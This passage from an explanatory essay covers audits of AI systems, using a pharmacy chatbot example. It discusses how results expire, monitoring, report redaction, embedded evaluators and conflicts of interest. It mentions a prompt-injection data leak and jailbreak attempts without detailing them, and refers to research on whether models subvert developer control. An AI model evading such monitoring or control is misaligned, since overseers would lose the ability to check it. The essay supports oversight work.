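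Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions state the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically when one of them changes. Companies should warn auditors about upcoming changes. Parts of a company that change slowly, such as its governance, need only periodic review, while new releases and serious incidents should prompt a new review. Automated monitoring covers day-to-day changes. Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody has agreed how big a change must be to require a new assessment, and they don't want auditors to overreact to small ones.

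For the pharmacy, the two sides could settle this in advance:

| Event | What the auditor retests |
|---|---|
| The pharmacy edits a leaflet | Questions about that medicine |
| The pharmacy changes its instructions | Old and new dosing questions, plus harmless ones |
| The developer changes the model or a relevant filter | The same, plus the message from finding A and the other attacks |
| Someone publishes a new kind of attack | The attacks only |
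| A customer reports a dangerous dose | That question and close variants, with dosing answers switched off meanwhile |
| Six months pass without any of these | A sample of everything |

The row on new attacks is there because a result can become outdated even if the system doesn't change. CNAS (2026) reports that by January 2026, 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's defenses had produced no universal jailbreak. In February, the UK AI Security Institute developed a new way of attacking closed models.

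Monitoring has to catch changes that nobody announces. After the audit, a program could take over the daily control questions by sending 50 dosing questions a day and having a model grade the replies. If the rate of dangerous replies went back to 6%, a perfect grader would have a 95% chance of catching at least one on the first day. With the error rates that Timm and colleagues measured for their grader, the chance would be about 90%, and a pharmacist would have to read only about one false alarm a day. Smaller changes would take longer to detect. If the rate rose from zero to 0.5%, even a perfect grader would need 12 days for a 95% chance of catching a dangerous reply.

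The program should rotate its questions, include harmless ones, and grade the content of replies as well as count refusals. Some safeguards give no sign that they are active. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement at the launch of Fable 5 that the model's limits on help with developing advanced AI models "will not be visible to the user". The model would give less useful help without refusing or handing over to another model. A pharmacy's customers don't ask about AI development, but if a developer ever limited help with questions about medicines in the same way, a monitor that counted only refusals would show no change.

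## Reporting on the whole audit, and who may read the report

After testing, the auditor combines the flaw records, clean results and retests in one report. Security testers have a settled format for such reports and fairly settled customs about who may read them.

### What a penetration-test report contains

The garden shop's report would open with a page for the owner, who has to decide what to spend and may not know what a database query is. The next pages would give the scope, dates and methods. Most of the report would list the findings, each with its evidence, severity and recommended repair. A good report also states the limits of the test, for example that the tester had five days and did not test the payment company's servers.

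The shop pays for the report, normally owns it under the contract, and decides who sees it. If a large customer asks for proof of testing, the shop will often send only a short letter from the testing firm confirming that it tested the site on certain dates. Keeping the report private hides unfixed flaws from thieves. It also makes for better tests, because a shop that expected every flaw to become public might ask for an easier test.

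### Why an AI audit needs other readers

The shop loses money if it ignores its report, and it can repair its own site. Finding B, the unsafe dosing advice, mainly hurts the pharmacy's customers, who can't repair anything. They can only decide whether to trust the assistant, and for that they need to know what the auditor found. A regulator deciding whether the assistant may stay online needs the same information in more detail.

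If the pharmacy owned the report, it could withhold it and hire another auditor. Suppose each audit has a 30% chance of missing finding B. A company that commissions three independent audits and shows only the most favorable report has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one without that finding, even if all three auditors work carefully.

Full publication would prevent this, but it would also reveal the message that triggers the data leak (finding A), and that message may work on other pharmacies' tools. Publishing a redacted version and giving the regulator the complete one avoids that problem if the regulator has staff who can judge the evidence. Either way, the auditor should have the right to publish written into the contract before testing starts, while neither side knows whether the results will be embarrassing.

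*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends transparency by default. Readers should be able to judge the quality and limits of an evaluation, and other evaluators should be able to repeat it where feasible.

### Factual review, redaction and vetoes

Developers usually want to read a report before the public does. The reasons given in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) are to protect confidential information and to check the facts. Fact-checking is hard to object to, since the pharmacists who graded the doses could have misread a leaflet.

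There is also a reasonable case for confidentiality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A developer that couldn't keep any of this private would probably show evaluators less.

But the contract excerpts that OpenAI published alongside its reasons go well beyond fact-checking. One requires assessors to get written approval before publishing research based on their work. Another makes both the assessor's work product and the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor might not be free to tell readers about the restrictions. A third is less restrictive and exempts noncommercial research on versions that are already public.

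A veto can influence a report even if the company never uses it. An evaluator who expects an argument over a paragraph may soften it in the first draft without readers knowing. Jurkovic and colleagues made some changes to their review after feedback from Anthropic, which chose not to veto it. They describe the changes as minor, which is probably true, but outsiders can't check.

Redaction is milder, though it can still remove a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether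 its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Every audit report should include a statement like this, because a company with nothing to hide has very little to lose from it.

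Even with such a statement, readers depend on the evaluator's judgment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards on that basis, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. For example, in METR's assessment of Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. Other experts, who might have read it differently, can't see it.

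The pharmacy has a much weaker case for redaction, because a wrong dose for a feverish child is not a trade secret and any pharmacist can check the dose against a leaflet.

### AEF-1 and the letter on embedded evaluators

The best-known attempt to settle such terms in advance is AEF-1, which requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy. The AI Evaluator Forum published it as a standard and checklist on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so evaluators wrote these rules for themselves.

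Section 2.2 of AEF-1 prohibits a company from having organizational or financial control over the evaluator of its system. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including certain shareholdings and jobs.

In September 2026 several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its staff and systems. The forum responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

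- AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and never make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, which may protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
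- Companies don't retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on funding even after reaching them.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The closed list of reasons for redaction would improve almost any audit contract, because it doesn't allow redactions made to avoid embarrassment. But the list includes "intellectual property", a broad term that Anthropic could probably have used to justify many of its redactions.

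### The first embedded assessments

On October 15, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like" access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes that project's publication terms.

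| | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks from early December | Four months, with a team of six |
| Subject | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behavior | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| What OpenAI can redact | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
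| Other limits on publication | No results about internal-only models | Nothing from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions and refused confirmations affect the conclusions |

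These terms are better than those in the 2025 contract excerpts, mainly because both evaluators can describe their restrictions. But almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so OpenAI could use Transluce's redaction clause to remove most of the evidence. The ban on results about internal-only models is also a serious limit, because a developer's most capable model may be unreleased. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is the closest equivalent here to a regulator who reads the full version, but it belongs to the organization under assessment.

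Critics still find the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The forum had proposed some conditions two months earlier, but no company had to accept them.

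Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. If so, the penetration tester's rules on ownership would suit that work, but it shouldn't count as public oversight.

### Are the evaluators independent?

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the forum's members are independent at all. The post describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move among all these organizations. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement between oil companies and the groups that monitor them. The post quotes a good test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

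A shared funder is weaker evidence of bias than a direct payment. Someone who gives money because they fear an AI catastrophe may even prefer harsh findings, but that preference is also a reason for readers to want to know who the funders are.

People involved in the forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (December 3, 2026) finds several loopholes in AEF-1.

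The first concerns jobs. AEF-1's question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the provider last month, or is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. In Bak-Coleman's most striking example, the checklist for METR's November assessment of Anthropic recorded "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic.

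The wording of AEF-1 supports this criticism, though Section 2.4 also says in general terms that the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and job talks surely qualify. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific question in the checklist would catch them. METR apparently disclosed the talks anyway, since Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures. A less scrupulous evaluator could answer only the narrow question, so the forum should add a broader one. Disclosing job talks may not be enough, and it would be safer to take the person involved off the evaluation. OpenAI includes "cool off periods" in its protocols for embedded assessments, which could help if they cover job offers.

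Section 2.2 has another loophole, because it bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show that the investment gives Anthropic any control over Goodfire. Still, extending section 2.2 to competitors would take only a few words.

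Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That hope is the hardest of these problems to fix. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but the two plan to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027 and haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing about OpenAI while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the next project. Transluce may well write exactly what it thinks, but a disclosure form can't prove that it did.

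### Accreditation for testers and auditors

CREST, a nonprofit founded in Britain, examines individual security testers and accredits the firms that employ them, so clients don't have to judge competence and honesty by themselves. An accredited firm that behaves badly can lose its accreditation.

Under CBEST, which the Bank of England launched in 2014, a bank hires accredited specialists to work out who is likely to attack it and then imitate those attackers on its live systems. TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank published in 2018, works much the same way. EU law now requires the financial firms that regulators select to take such a test, normally every three years. The bank pays, but the authorities oversee the test and receive a summary of the findings with a plan for repairs. A bank therefore can't hide a bad result from its regulator, although the public never reads the summary.

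AI auditors have nothing as well established. The European Commission's AI Office is developing a system to score outside evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop where experts from 19 organizations discussed a proposal that evaluators should know the subject, have the necessary testing skills, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts liked the proposal overall but raised some concerns, and the AI Office says its views may change.

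Keeping the scores for skill and independence separate would be sensible, because if the AI Office added them together, a highly skilled evaluator that depended on the developer for its income could still score well. Strict independence rules could also exclude needed expertise in a field this small, because many of the people who know how to test advanced models learned to do so at the companies that make them. Bak-Coleman describes a useful compromise from American heart associations, whose guideline panels let a member with a conflict of interest join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

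The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund them, so that they needn't depend on the companies they assess. It slightly overstates the problem in saying that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select, since METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations of Chinese models with no company involvement. But METR did most of the evaluations on that list in partnership with the developer. It accepts no payment for them, although companies have provided access to their models and free use of them.

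Accreditation could also reward the wrong skills. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed accreditation system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Finding B shows how this might happen. An auditor could be excellent at finding jailbreaks for biological weapons and still miss that a child's dose is too high. For that part of the audit, a pharmacist's license is a better qualification than a certificate in AI testing.

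### The pharmacy's report

The contract gives the pharmacy and the developer ten working days to correct facts and request redactions, but the auditor sends the urgent warning about finding B without waiting for their response. They can ask the auditor to remove customers' details, working attacks and genuine trade secrets. The auditor decides on everything else and publishes 30 days after delivering the draft. The pharmacy and its regulator receive the complete version, and the developer receives the parts about its model. Hazardous replies, such as a workable method of poisoning, are left out of both versions.

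The public version should fit on about one page:

| Part | Public version | What the complete version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | In ten working days, the auditor found a leak of prescription details and dangerous dosing advice for children | Recommended repairs, in order of urgency |
| Not tested | "We did not test medicines other than the ten listed, languages other than English, Spanish and Vietnamese, or later versions of the assistant, and our results do not show that it is safe in those cases." | The systems and subjects that the scope excluded |
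| Conditions | The dates, the website and the model identifier; no access to the model's weights; who paid | The contract, the assistant's instructions and the leaflets |
| Method | 5,000 queries, divided by behavior; two independent pharmacists graded the dosing replies | The questions, except those held back for retests |
| Finding A | One test account's details reached another in 14 of 20 attempts; the pharmacy has repaired the tool | The message that caused the leak, and the tool's log |
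| Finding B | 12 of 200 replies were dangerous (6%; 95% interval 3.5% to 10% for the ten questions tested), and two of the doses could damage a child's liver; dosing answers for children are off until a retest produces 3,000 clean attempts | All 200 replies, with each pharmacist's grades |
| Clean results | No unconfirmed changes in 300 refill requests drawn at random from past messages; the true rate for similar requests is probably below 1% | The requests and replies |
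| Conflicts of interest | Any job, job talks, consulting or shares in the past four years that involve the pharmacy, the developer or their competitors | The staff concerned, and what each of them worked on |
| Redactions and disputes | What kind of material the auditor removed, at whose request, and whether the conclusions depend on it; the pharmacy's reply, if it disagrees | The removed material, except hazardous replies and customers' details |
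| Expiry | The results lapse if the model, its filters, the instructions or the leaflets change | The agreed list of retests |
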